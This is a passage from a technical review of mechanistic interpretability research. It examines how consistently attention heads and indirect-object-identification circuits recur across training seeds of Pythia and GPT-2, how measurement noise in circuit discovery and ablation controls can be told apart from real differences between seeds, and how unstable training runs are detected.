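S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ max_g [ mean over prompts p of cos(A_h(p), A_g(p)) ], summed over runs n ≠ m

The order of heads within a layer does not affect the score, because step 4 searches all of them. A layer's stability is the mean of S(h) over its heads.

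Early and late layers were more stable than middle ones. In one 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, scores rose slightly. Most heads still matched heads in a similar layer, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

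Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlations were −0.51 and −0.82 in the 12-layer models and ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the 8-layer models. The correlations of exactly 1 or −1 in the 2-layer models are uninformative, because any two points lie on a line.

To test whether unstable heads matter, they set each head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated this drop in performance with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative with depth, so unstable heads in later layers tended to be more important than stable heads in the same layer. With only 8 heads in a layer, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so this test supports at most the trend over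 layers.

AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, with almost no reduction in prediction quality. The gain was small in shallow models with MLPs. The 8-layer comparison is more convincing because both optimizers used the same learning rate, with a weight decay of 0.1 for AdamW and none for Adam. In the 12-layer pair, AdamW also used twice the learning rate, which could explain part of the improvement.

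Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads. They measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. CKA and the cosine of attention patterns are on different scales, so a higher CKA score doesn't establish that the residual stream is more stable. Different heads in two runs could still plausibly add up to similar representations.

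### Why the scores may mislead

Best matching raises the score of every head, even one with no true counterpart. If similarities between unrelated heads were normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the best of 8 candidates would score 0.64 on average, and the best of 16 would score 0.68. This may partly explain why the gap between layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer.

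A head can also match well across seeds because the candidate heads resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers are similar to their neighbours, while those in middle layers are the most distinct. If a layer's heads are nearly identical, each will have a good match in any other run, even if no particular head there performs the same function. A useful control would be each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer and run. If a head scores 0.70 with a head from another seed and 0.68 with a neighbour, the higher score is little evidence of a specific counterpart.

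Shared attention to the first token can also inflate similarity. Heads often put much of their attention there when nothing else in the text is relevant to them. Take two heads that each put 80% of their attention on the first token, and let one put the remaining 20% on "Mary" and the other on "John". The cosine similarity of those two rows is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

although the heads attend to different names. If we leave out the first token, the similarity is 0. Bali and colleagues describe no correction for this.

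Part of the effect of prompt length also comes from the similarity measure itself. At the first position a head can attend only to itself, so every pair of heads agrees there. A perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends to the current token agree only at that position, so their similarity on n tokens is 1/n, which is 0.20 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Longer prompts may expose real differences between seeds, but they would lower the scores of unrelated heads even if they didn't.

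These distortions mostly raise scores, so they don't explain the low scores in the middle layers. But they make it hard to tell how much more stable the first layer is.

The results are also difficult to apply to Pythia, which uses rotary attention and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The 12-layer models were trained on nine billion tokens, which Pythia reaches at about step 4,300, only just after the IOI roles appear. Training length is difficult to compare because Bali and colleagues used batches of only five sequences, and so made far more updates per token. Still, some of the instability they measured could come from heads that had not finished forming.

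### Which side of the AdamW comparison Pythia is on

Tang and colleagues found that Pythia's embedding rows for unused tokens shrink during training but keep their direction. These rows get no gradient from the loss, so the shrinking must come from the optimizer's weight decay.

The rows keep their direction, which suggests that the weight decay is the kind used in AdamW. AdamW multiplies every weight by the same number slightly below one, which shortens a row without changing its direction. The older method adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it. Adam then moves large and small weights towards zero by about the same amount, so small weights reach zero first and the row changes direction.

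Pythia therefore seems closer to the more stable half of Bali and colleagues' models, at least in kind. The amount of weight decay also matters, and the same unused rows could be used to check the value in the training configuration. If the learning rate for the 160M model falls along a cosine curve from 0.0006 to a tenth of that by step 115,000 and then stays constant, a weight decay of 0.1 would leave the unused rows at about 2% of their original length, and 0.01 would leave about 67%. If the value is nearer 0.01, the gain that Bali and colleagues found at 0.1 may not apply to Pythia.

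All ten PolyPythias seeds of a given size use the same weight decay, so testing how it affects the stability of attention heads would require new training runs.

### What this means for the IOI circuit

If layers are counted from one, as Bali and colleagues count them, Pythia-160M's induction heads are 42% to 50% of the way through the network, its S-inhibition heads 58% to 67%, and its name-movers 75% to 92%. The range where the least stable layers occurred includes all of the induction and S-inhibition heads and some of the name-movers. If Pythia behaves like these GPT-style models, the S-inhibition heads are most at risk of being unstable across seeds.

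But a low average for a layer doesn't mean that its IOI heads are unstable. If two of eight heads had perfect counterparts and the other six scored 0.6, the layer would average 0.70. The circuit uses only 3 of the 24 heads in layers 6 and 7, and those could be the stable ones. The prompts were also general text, on which an S-inhibition head may have no role. A better comparison would use IOI prompts and include only attention from the relevant positions, such as the final "to" and the second "John".

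Two S-inhibition heads could agree on every IOI prompt and differ on everything else.

### Partial evidence across seeds

No published study appears to have run the full set of IOI role tests on the PolyPythias seeds. The closest head-level evidence comes from Stanford's GPT-2 runs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined five of these runs that differ only in seed, along with OpenAI's original GPT-2 small.

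They paired prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so that one calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". At the final token, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt, and counted how often the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They tried every head and every pair of heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, then looked for the smallest set that switched the answer more than 90% of the time.

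| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 8.7, 9.0 |

In every seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough, and it always combined a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. This is good evidence that the decisive heads can be in similar layers across seeds. The head numbers vary as expected if they were arbitrary. Head 8.7 appears in two seeds, but five random picks from 12 heads would include a repeat about 62% of the time.

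All three heads in OpenAI's model are S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the layer-8 heads in the five seeds may also do S-inhibition. The later heads are in the layers where GPT-2 small has its name-movers. We can only guess these roles from the heads' positions, because He and colleagues report no tests of what the heads do. The switch depends only on heads that carry the difference between the two prompts at the final token, so it does not identify the previous-token and induction heads that act earlier in the sentence.

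OpenAI's model also differs from the five seeds in training text and recipe, so the contrast between them is not due to seed alone. The count of two heads in all five seeds depends on the cutoff. At 95%, seeds 49 and 343 would need three. Five seeds is also a small sample. If 45% of all possible seeds used some other arrangement, a sample of five would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

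He and colleagues also followed one seed over the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps. The number of heads it needed at the 95% cutoff went from two to three and back, while its accuracy stayed above 97%. If we compared seeds only at their last checkpoint, we could mistake a fluctuation like this for a lasting difference between them.

The closest study on PolyPythias is by Dahiya and Blondin, who tested nine 160M runs, each at the point in training where its logits most strongly favor the wrong name. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a new name improved the logit difference in all nine runs, by 1.08 on average and by at least 0.58. Every run is therefore sensitive to the repetition at this point, but because the test changes only the prompt, it cannot show which heads respond to the repetition.

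Dahiya and Blondin's two closely studied 160M models also differ later in training. In the released model, the copying heads that first harm the answer eventually help it, but Dahiya and Blondin report no such reversal in the separately trained one. The models were trained on different text as well as with different seeds, so the difference may not be due to seed alone. A list of head roles at the last checkpoint would miss this kind of difference.

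### Comparing algorithms without matching heads

Comparing seeds may not require matching heads. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a score called Congruity that estimates whether two models use the same algorithm, even if nobody can describe the algorithm.

For each model, they make several versions by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then test whether one version of model 1 is at least as close to another version of model 1 as to a version of model 2, measuring closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set of internal representations into the other. They repeat the test starting from model 2. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. If s is the total after n rounds of both tests, then

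Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models are indistinguishable, each answer is yes about half the time, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If versions of the same model are always closest to each other, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models of each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01, so the score seems to vary with how similar the algorithms are.

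On IOI, Sun and Toneva report averages of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, compared with 0.13 for pairs from different families. They connect this with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. They conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on this task, and that interpreting the smaller model would therefore be enough.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Models in one family share a tokenizer and training text, and all the original Pythia models even saw the same batches in the same order. This could make their representations similar even if they use different algorithms. Treating 160M and 2.8B as equivalent also ignores the duplicate-token heads that Tigges and colleagues found in larger Pythia models but not in 160M. A seed study should detect such differences, even if they are only implementation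 details.

PolyPythias would be a useful test of Congruity because its seeds share an architecture, tokenizer and text but not their batches. High scores between seeds would mean little without a contrasting case, so the test needs at least one pair of seeds that role tests show to be different. The method also requires finding each seed's circuit first, to identify the components outside it.

### A seed-by-seed IOI study

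The missing experiment is to run the IOI role tests on all ten seeds of Pythia-160M and all ten of Pythia-410M. The two 410M runs with unstable training belong in a separate group. The tools already exist, and testing the other eighteen runs at 20 checkpoints each would require 360 circuit analyses.

Every run has to use the same prompts, because a model can use partly different circuits for different sentence templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports this for two templates in a Pythia model. With both templates, the model uses head 4.5 to detect the repeated name. One template also repeats the word "to", and with that template the model also uses head 4.5 on the second "to" and passes the result through head 6.5. If two seeds were tested on different mixtures of templates, this difference between templates could be mistaken for a difference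 between seeds. Results should therefore be reported for each template as well as overall.

The search should also start from scratch in each seed and cover every layer. Looking for S-inhibition heads only in layers 6 and 7, where the original run has them, would guarantee that their position matched across seeds.

| What to record | How | Original Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Roles present | Raw test scores for every head, and the roles that pass | All the main roles except duplicate-token |
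| Number of heads | Count per role, with the share of the effect that comes from the strongest head | 3 induction, 3 S-inhibition, 4 name-mover |
| Relative depth | (Layer + 1) / number of layers, for each role | Induction 0.42–0.50, S-inhibition 0.58–0.67, name-mover 0.75–0.92 |
| Onset | Last checkpoint without the role and first with it | Name-movers between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Path-patching ratios | One for each link, with each role's contribution and its sign | Above 70% into the logits, generally above 50% for the other two |

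The signed contributions should carry the most weight, since the ratios alone can hide a change of mechanism. The number of heads should carry the least, since several heads can share one role. Path patching from previous-token heads to induction heads would also help, by measuring a link that Tigges and colleagues' ratios leave out. Altering the name and the position separately, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, would show which of the two the S-inhibition heads pass on in each seed.

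Deciding in advance what counts as the same circuit is important because almost any two seeds will differ in some way. One reasonable set of rules is below.

| Verdict | What one would find |
|---|---|
| Same circuit | Heads that detect repetition feed S-inhibition heads, which steer name-movers. Each link has a ratio above 50%, and the main contributions have the same signs as in the original run |
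| Variant | The chain is intact, but one part works differently. Duplicate-token heads replace induction heads, for example, or copy suppression supplies most of the logit difference |
| Different circuit | The model does the task but a link is missing. For example, no heads steer the name-movers away from the repeated name, or most of the effect on the logits comes from heads with none of the expected roles |
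| No verdict | The model doesn't prefer the correct name, so there is no working circuit to compare |

Under these rules, a change in head numbers, a shift of one layer or a later onset would not make a circuit different, though all three are worth reporting. The 50% cutoff is a judgment based on what Tigges and colleagues found in the original models, so a study should also report how many verdicts change at 40% or 60%.

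A variant that recurs would be the most informative outcome. If four of the ten 160M seeds had duplicate-token heads and six did not, the original run would lack them by chance because of its seed, and we would not need model size to explain why the larger models have them. If none of the ten had them while all the stable 410M runs did, size would be the better explanation.

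## Telling differences between seeds from errors of measurement

Suppose we analyze two Pythia-160M runs and find duplicate-token heads in only one. The runs may differ, or we may have missed heads in the other run that we would find by repeating the analysis with new prompts. We cannot tell which is true from one analysis per run.

Papers use "seed" for two different things. Changing the training seed produces a different model, while changing an analysis seed affects only how researchers examine a model with fixed weights. An analysis seed may determine the prompts, the starting point of a search, or the heads removed in a control experiment. The nine seeds in *Start Making Sense(s)* are training seeds. Extra analysis seeds make us more certain about one model, but they don't increase the number of training runs.

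The table lists five ways in which two analyses of the same model can disagree.

| Source of error | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | One analysis uses John and Mary, the other Alice and Bob | Weak edges enter or leave the circuit |
| Corruption method | One sets removed outputs to zero, the other takes them from another prompt | One circuit is much larger |
| Faithfulness threshold | One circuit must keep 80% of performance, the other 90% | One circuit has extra heads |
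| Role threshold | One analysis requires stronger attention to the expected token | The number of induction heads differs |
| Random choices inside the analysis | Two searches start from different random values | Different edges, with the same accuracy |

### How much circuits change with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) measured how the choice of prompts affects the circuits found by EAP-IG, the gradient-based search that Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and searched for a circuit with each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years.

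The table gives their IOI results. Overlap is the average Jaccard similarity between the edges of two circuits, and error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Model | Bootstrap: overlap, error | New prompts: overlap, error | Paraphrases: overlap, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67, 11% | 0.88, 3% | 0.89, 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39, 66% | 0.86, 15% | 0.88, 16% |
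| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34, 69% | 0.76, 22% | 0.74, 18% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small does not meet that threshold, while the subject-verb circuit in the same model was identical every time.

The Llama bootstrap figures are a poor guide to Pythia. Those circuits disagree with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, and we can't infer much about working circuits from how much failing ones differ from each other. Bootstrap datasets also gave much less stable circuits than new prompts, which is odd because in theory the two should vary by about the same amount if the datasets are the same size. The conditions probably differed in some other way too. IOI prompts are easy to generate, so a seed study can use new ones without having to explain this discrepancy.

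The instability begins with individual edges, whose measured effects vary across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. With EAP, the cruder predecessor of EAP-IG, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 70 prompts, as Tigges and colleagues did, would leave a standard error of about 6% of the mean in the first case and at least 12% in the second. Errors of this size can move a borderline edge across the cutoff, but don't matter for an edge far above it.

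A better scoring rule removes some of this noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose CEAP, which moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps and scores each component of an edge's signal as

Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ), summed over k = 0, ..., K − 1

where aₖ is the signal at step k and gₖ is the gradient of the task metric with respect to it. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the signal. Suppose there are two steps, with gradients 1 and 0, and the signal changes by 0 in the first step and by 3 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1.5, although the signal moved only when it had no effect on the answer. CEAP gives it 0. In tests that included Pythia-160M, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more when the prompts changed.

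Wu and colleagues also found that Pythia-160M uses different edges for different IOI templates, which is another reason to test every run on the same templates.

### How much they change with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, retested the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit scored as less faithful when they replaced the removed heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt than when they used average outputs. Averaging over more prompts also raised the measured faithfulness.

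Faithfulness can also mislead on single prompts, because it divides the circuit's change in the task metric by the full model's change. If the full model changes by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 0.2. For one subject-verb prompt, Wu and colleagues found a 31-edge circuit whose faithfulness was 0.27 from perfect, while larger circuits were off by as much as 80. A seed that does IOI weakly would have more prompts with a tiny denominator, which alone could make its circuit look bad. Averaging the numerator and denominator over prompts before dividing avoids most of this problem.

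The number of heads counted as induction heads depends on the threshold used. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) scores each head in Pythia 1B by how many times more attention it gives to the induction target than it would if it spread its attention evenly. Three heads score above 50, six above 30 and eleven above 10. Ablating the top three removes 94% of the model's accuracy on an induction test. Two seeds with three and six "induction heads" could therefore be nearly the same.

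### Different circuits from repeated searches of one model

Some methods search for circuits randomly. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 20 searches on GPT-2 small, each starting randomly and learning which edges to keep. The resulting circuits had about 987 edges on average and nearly perfect IOI accuracy. Together they used 6,560 different edges, but only 20 appeared in every circuit.

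Another of their tests used ACDC, a method that removes edges one by one, starting from the last layer. Changing the order of heads within a layer changed the circuit, even though that order is arbitrary. When they replaced the signals on removed edges with signals from another prompt, all the circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any of them. Replacing the signals with zero instead made the average circuit six times larger, and all the circuits shared 302 of 6,951 edges.

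Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model contains many distinct mechanisms for one task and that searches find different ones, which would make the variation a fact about the model and not just noise. The count of 20 shared edges is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an edge that each search finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 searches. The searches also agree far more than chance would predict, since twenty random sets of 987 edges would together cover about 15,000 of GPT-2 small's edges and would almost certainly have none in common.

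The test of success was also lenient, since a circuit only had to score the right name above the wrong one with the rest of the model set to zero. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the goal was to get IOI right and 0.34 when it was to match the model's full predictions.

Their smallest circuit shows how a lenient test can go wrong. Its three edges run from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, and it gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. Head 10.7 is one of GPT-2 small's negative name-movers. Nothing in this circuit feeds the head's queries or keys, so it should attend evenly to the whole prompt and lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If this explanation is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, without the S-inhibition heads that steer attention in the full model.

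Whichever interpretation is correct, one search per seed is not enough. If repeated searches of the same model find different edges, then finding different edges in two seeds is not evidence that the seeds differ.

### The misleading control in Pythia 1B

Ablating any group of heads can disturb a model, so researchers compare the effect of ablating the heads they picked with the effect of ablating random heads from the same layers. Xu's experiment on Pythia 1B shows why this control needs more than one random set of heads.

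The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing two random tokens A B, then filler, then A again at the end. With all its heads intact, Pythia 1B's top prediction was B for 4.05% of the sequences. This fell to 0% when the eleven heads with induction scores above 10 were ablated.

For the control, Xu ablated the same number of other heads, chosen at random, in each of the same layers. Accuracy rose to 36.05%. On its own, this result would suggest that these layers contain many heads that suppress induction. Xu then repeated the control with eight new random draws.

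| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.05% |
| Eleven induction heads | 0% |
| First random draw | 36.05% |
| Eight further draws, average | 8.02% |
| Eight further draws, range | 0.65% to 28.30% |

The first draw gave a higher score than the other eight. One of those reached 28.30%, and the remaining seven averaged about 5.1%, close to the intact model's score. Xu tried ablating the suspicious heads on their own and leaving them out of the original draw, but found no consistent mechanism behind the jump.

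The 36% result was misleading because it depended on which heads the draw happened to include, and a single draw can't show how much the result varies between draws. An error bar over prompts would only have made it look precise, since the standard error with 2,000 sequences is about one percentage point. Controls in two training runs could easily differ as much as these draws did, for the same reason. The spread also varies between models. In OLMo 1B, the eight draws ranged from 0.75% to 1.95%.

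Xu recommends at least five random draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect. I'd want more to compare seeds. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would still do more damage than all five random draws one time in six. Using 19 draws would reduce that to one time in 20.

The same paper's experiment with training seeds lacks one of these controls. Xu trained six 51M-parameter models to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one model, the four important heads were all in layer 0. Ablating the heads with the same numbers in a second model cut its accuracy from 52.6% to 25.1%, and Xu concludes that both models use the same heads. But head numbers are arbitrary across seeds, and the random control for the second model covered only layers 6 and 7, so ablating any four heads in layer 0 might have reduced accuracy as much.

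### Self-repair

Even a perfectly repeatable ablation can give a wrong picture of a head's normal role, because later parts of the model may compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this in several models, including Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later components. Then

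self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Suppose the main name-mover in each of two seeds adds 2.0 to the score for "Mary". When that head is ablated, later components make up 0.4 of the loss in one seed and 1.5 in the other, so the score falls by 1.6 and 0.5. A study that counts only effects above 1.0 would find a name-mover in the first seed but not in the second, although both heads contribute the same amount when nothing is ablated. The seeds do differ in how much their later components compensate for ablation, but that is a separate finding.

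The compensation has several causes. Backup name-movers take over, as in GPT-2 small. Copy-suppression heads have less to suppress once the name-movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on IOI in GPT-2 small to two such heads. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and cancel less when the head is missing.

The last cause is simple arithmetic. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this alone can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

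*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected, can't fully explain self-repair.

Several choices reduce the problem:

- Measure each head's direct effect in the intact model, along with where it attends and what it copies. No ablation means no repair. This works for name-movers, but S-inhibition heads act mainly through other heads and need a different test.
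- Use path patching, which holds the other heads at their normal outputs, though the MLPs can still compensate.
- Replace a head's output with its output on another prompt, not with zero. Zero ablation tends to change the size of the residual stream most.
- Keep the final division at its original value during the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda say that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They also expect most important heads to stand out despite self-repair, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. The main risk of measurement error is with borderline heads and with name-movers that have strong backups.

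### Comparing variation within and between runs

To find out whether seeds differ by more than the measurement error, we have to repeat the whole analysis within each run. We could do this for the ten Pythia-160M runs.

1. Fix the templates, the corruption method and all thresholds before looking at the results.
2. Generate five separate sets of prompts, and use the same five in every run. An unusually hard set then affects all the runs.
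3. Search for the circuit and run the role tests from scratch on each set, with a new analysis seed each time. This takes 50 analyses per checkpoint.
4. Compare the spread among the five results for one run with the spread among the ten run averages.
5. Repeat the comparison with another reasonable corruption method and other thresholds, and report any conclusion that changes.

For a quantity such as the share of the logit difference that comes from copy suppression, the real variation between runs is approximately

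variance between runs = variance of the run averages − (variance within runs / m)

where m is the number of analyses per run. To keep hard prompt sets from inflating the variance within runs, first subtract each set's average over all ten runs.

Suppose the standard deviation within runs is 0.06 and m is 5. If the ten run averages have a standard deviation of 0.08, the estimated standard deviation of the real differences is 0.075, so almost all of the spread is real. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.03, the estimate is 0.013, and most of the spread is noise. If the estimated variance is negative, noise alone could explain the results.

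Overlap between circuits needs a similar baseline. If two analyses of one run overlap by 0.67, as in GPT-2 small, two seeds with the same circuit would also overlap by only about 0.67, even if their heads were matched perfectly. A score of 0.62 between seeds would then be close to the best possible result. For roles, reporting how often a run passes, such as "S-inhibition heads in three of five analyses", is more informative than reporting a yes or no.

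*The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which computes intervals that account for both the limited number of training seeds and the limited test set. Here, one would draw ten runs and a set of prompts, both with replacement, apply the same prompts to every chosen run, and recompute the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. With only ten runs, the interval will probably be somewhat too narrow.

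A formula for edge scores in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) would be the wrong choice for this purpose. It keeps an edge if the interval

μ ± z · σ / √τ

lies beyond a threshold, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over τ bootstrap datasets. But σ already estimates the uncertainty that comes from having few prompts. Dividing it by √τ makes the interval shrink whenever someone runs more bootstraps, even with no new data. With 100 bootstraps it is ten times too narrow. The formula may still be a useful filter for edges, but its intervals can't tell us whether two seeds differ.

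### What ten runs can rule out

Suppose the measurements are perfect and all ten runs have S-inhibition heads. If a fraction p of all possible runs lacked them, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The same calculation gives the bound for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all with the role | 95% upper bound on the share of runs without it |
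|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The rows for 8 and 18 apply if a study leaves out the two unstable 410M runs. If one of ten runs lacks the role, the upper bound rises to 39%.

The 20 runs pool 160M and 410M, so the 14% bound assumes that the role is equally likely to be missing at both sizes. Without that assumption, the bound can't be applied to either size, because finding the role in all 20 runs is just as compatible with it being missing from 26% of runs at 160M and none at 410M. A common rate seems doubtful for at least the duplicate-token role, since larger Pythia models have duplicate-token heads that the original 160M run lacks. Each size should therefore have its own bound.

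Measurement errors make these bounds less secure. If a test misses a role in 10% of the runs that have it, ten runs with the role will all pass only 35% of the time. One failure is then the expected result, and the first step should be to repeat the analysis of that run. False positives loosen the bound. If the test finds the role in half of the runs that lack it, ten passes out of ten are compatible with up to 52% of runs lacking the role.

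## Detecting unstable runs and examining their circuits

Two of the ten Pythia-410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had unstable training. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unstable runs using four sets of test questions on which every model does better than random guessing: ARC (Easy) and SciQ on science, Piqa on everyday physical reasoning, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. For each task, they called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for seeds of the same model size. They report that only these two of the 50 runs were outliers. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

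### How two outliers can hide each other

The rule works for one bad run but not for two, because bad runs inflate the standard deviation that the rule uses to judge them. Suppose eight seeds have the same accuracy and the other two are lower by d. The two low seeds pull the mean down by 0.2d, so they are only 0.8d below it. The standard deviation is

√(0.8 × (0.2d)² + 0.2 × (0.8d)²) = 0.4d

Each low seed is therefore 0.8d / 0.4d = 2.0 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule flags neither, no matter how large d is. A single low seed would be 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, and three equally low seeds would each be only 1.5 below.

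Two of ten seeds cannot both score more than 2.0 standard deviations below the mean on the same task, whatever the other eight score. If seeds 3 and 4 both failed the test by scoring too low, they must have failed on different tasks.

Even that seems unlikely. The paper reports one number for each 410M seed from a regression that predicts average standardized accuracy from weight statistics. It labels these numbers coefficients, but they are almost certainly the predicted accuracies, in standard deviations, because there is one per seed, they add up to zero, and their variance matches the variance the regression explains. The regression has an R² of 0.99, so the predictions should be close to the real accuracies. Seed 4 is at −2.80, seed 3 is at −0.57, and the other eight are between 0.29 and 0.49.

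The average over the four tasks has a variance of 0.98, compared with 1 for each task alone. This is only possible if each seed has nearly the same standardized score on all four tasks, so seed 3 can't have been below −2 on any of them. The rule as described should therefore flag only seed 4. The archived accuracies would show why seed 3 was also flagged.

A rule based on medians avoids the problem, because two bad runs out of ten barely move a median. Each run's distance is

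(x − median) / (1.48 × MAD)

where x is the run's score and MAD is the median of the runs' absolute distances from the median score. The factor of 1.48 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when scores are normally distributed. A common cutoff is 3.5. The table applies three rules to the predicted accuracies.

| Rule | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Lowest of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
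| Distance from the mean of all ten | −0.6 | −2.8 | 0.3 |
| Distance from the mean without seed 4 | −2.8 | Left out | −0.1 |
| Median rule | −9.4 | −30.9 | −1.1 |

Once we leave out seed 4, seed 3 stands out clearly. The real distances under the median rule are probably smaller, because predicted scores understate the differences between the stable seeds. With only ten runs, the MAD is also imprecise, so the rule will sometimes flag an ordinary run. We should check a flagged run's loss curve and weights before excluding it.

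Loss spikes and an abnormal path through training mark seed 3 as unstable regardless of its accuracy, and another group found both unstable runs by a different method.

### Finding when the spikes occur

Van der Wal and colleagues plot the training loss of the two outliers but don't state the steps at which it spikes. They refer readers to the public training logs, which contain the loss curves of all their runs. Researchers comparing circuits before and after a spike should take the steps from those logs, since a spike may begin and end between two released checkpoints.

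The released checkpoints can still narrow down the period. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how much a model's predictions change from one checkpoint to the next. They recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint assigns to each of 10,000 texts from the Pile, then subtracted the averages for each checkpoint and each text. If q₁ and q₂ are the resulting lists for two checkpoints and N is the number of texts, the KL divergence between the two is approximately

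‖q₁ − q₂‖² / 2N

They divide this by the average length of a text to get bits per byte. After the learning rate warmup, which takes the first 1,430 steps, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart typically differ by 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training and by 0.01 to 0.05 later. A spike shows up as a much larger change. Kishino and colleagues detected spikes in seeds 3 and 4 this way and excluded both runs from their analysis. The remaining 410M seeds differed from each other by about 0.1 bits per byte at the end of training.

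A damaged checkpoint file can look like a spike. In Pythia-1B, Kishino and colleagues found that the weights at step 116,000 were abnormally far from those at both neighbouring checkpoints, and they suspect the checkpoint was saved incorrectly. Comparing steps 115,000 and 117,000 would test this, because their weights should be close if only the file between them is bad. The same check is useful whenever a circuit seems to vanish at a single checkpoint.

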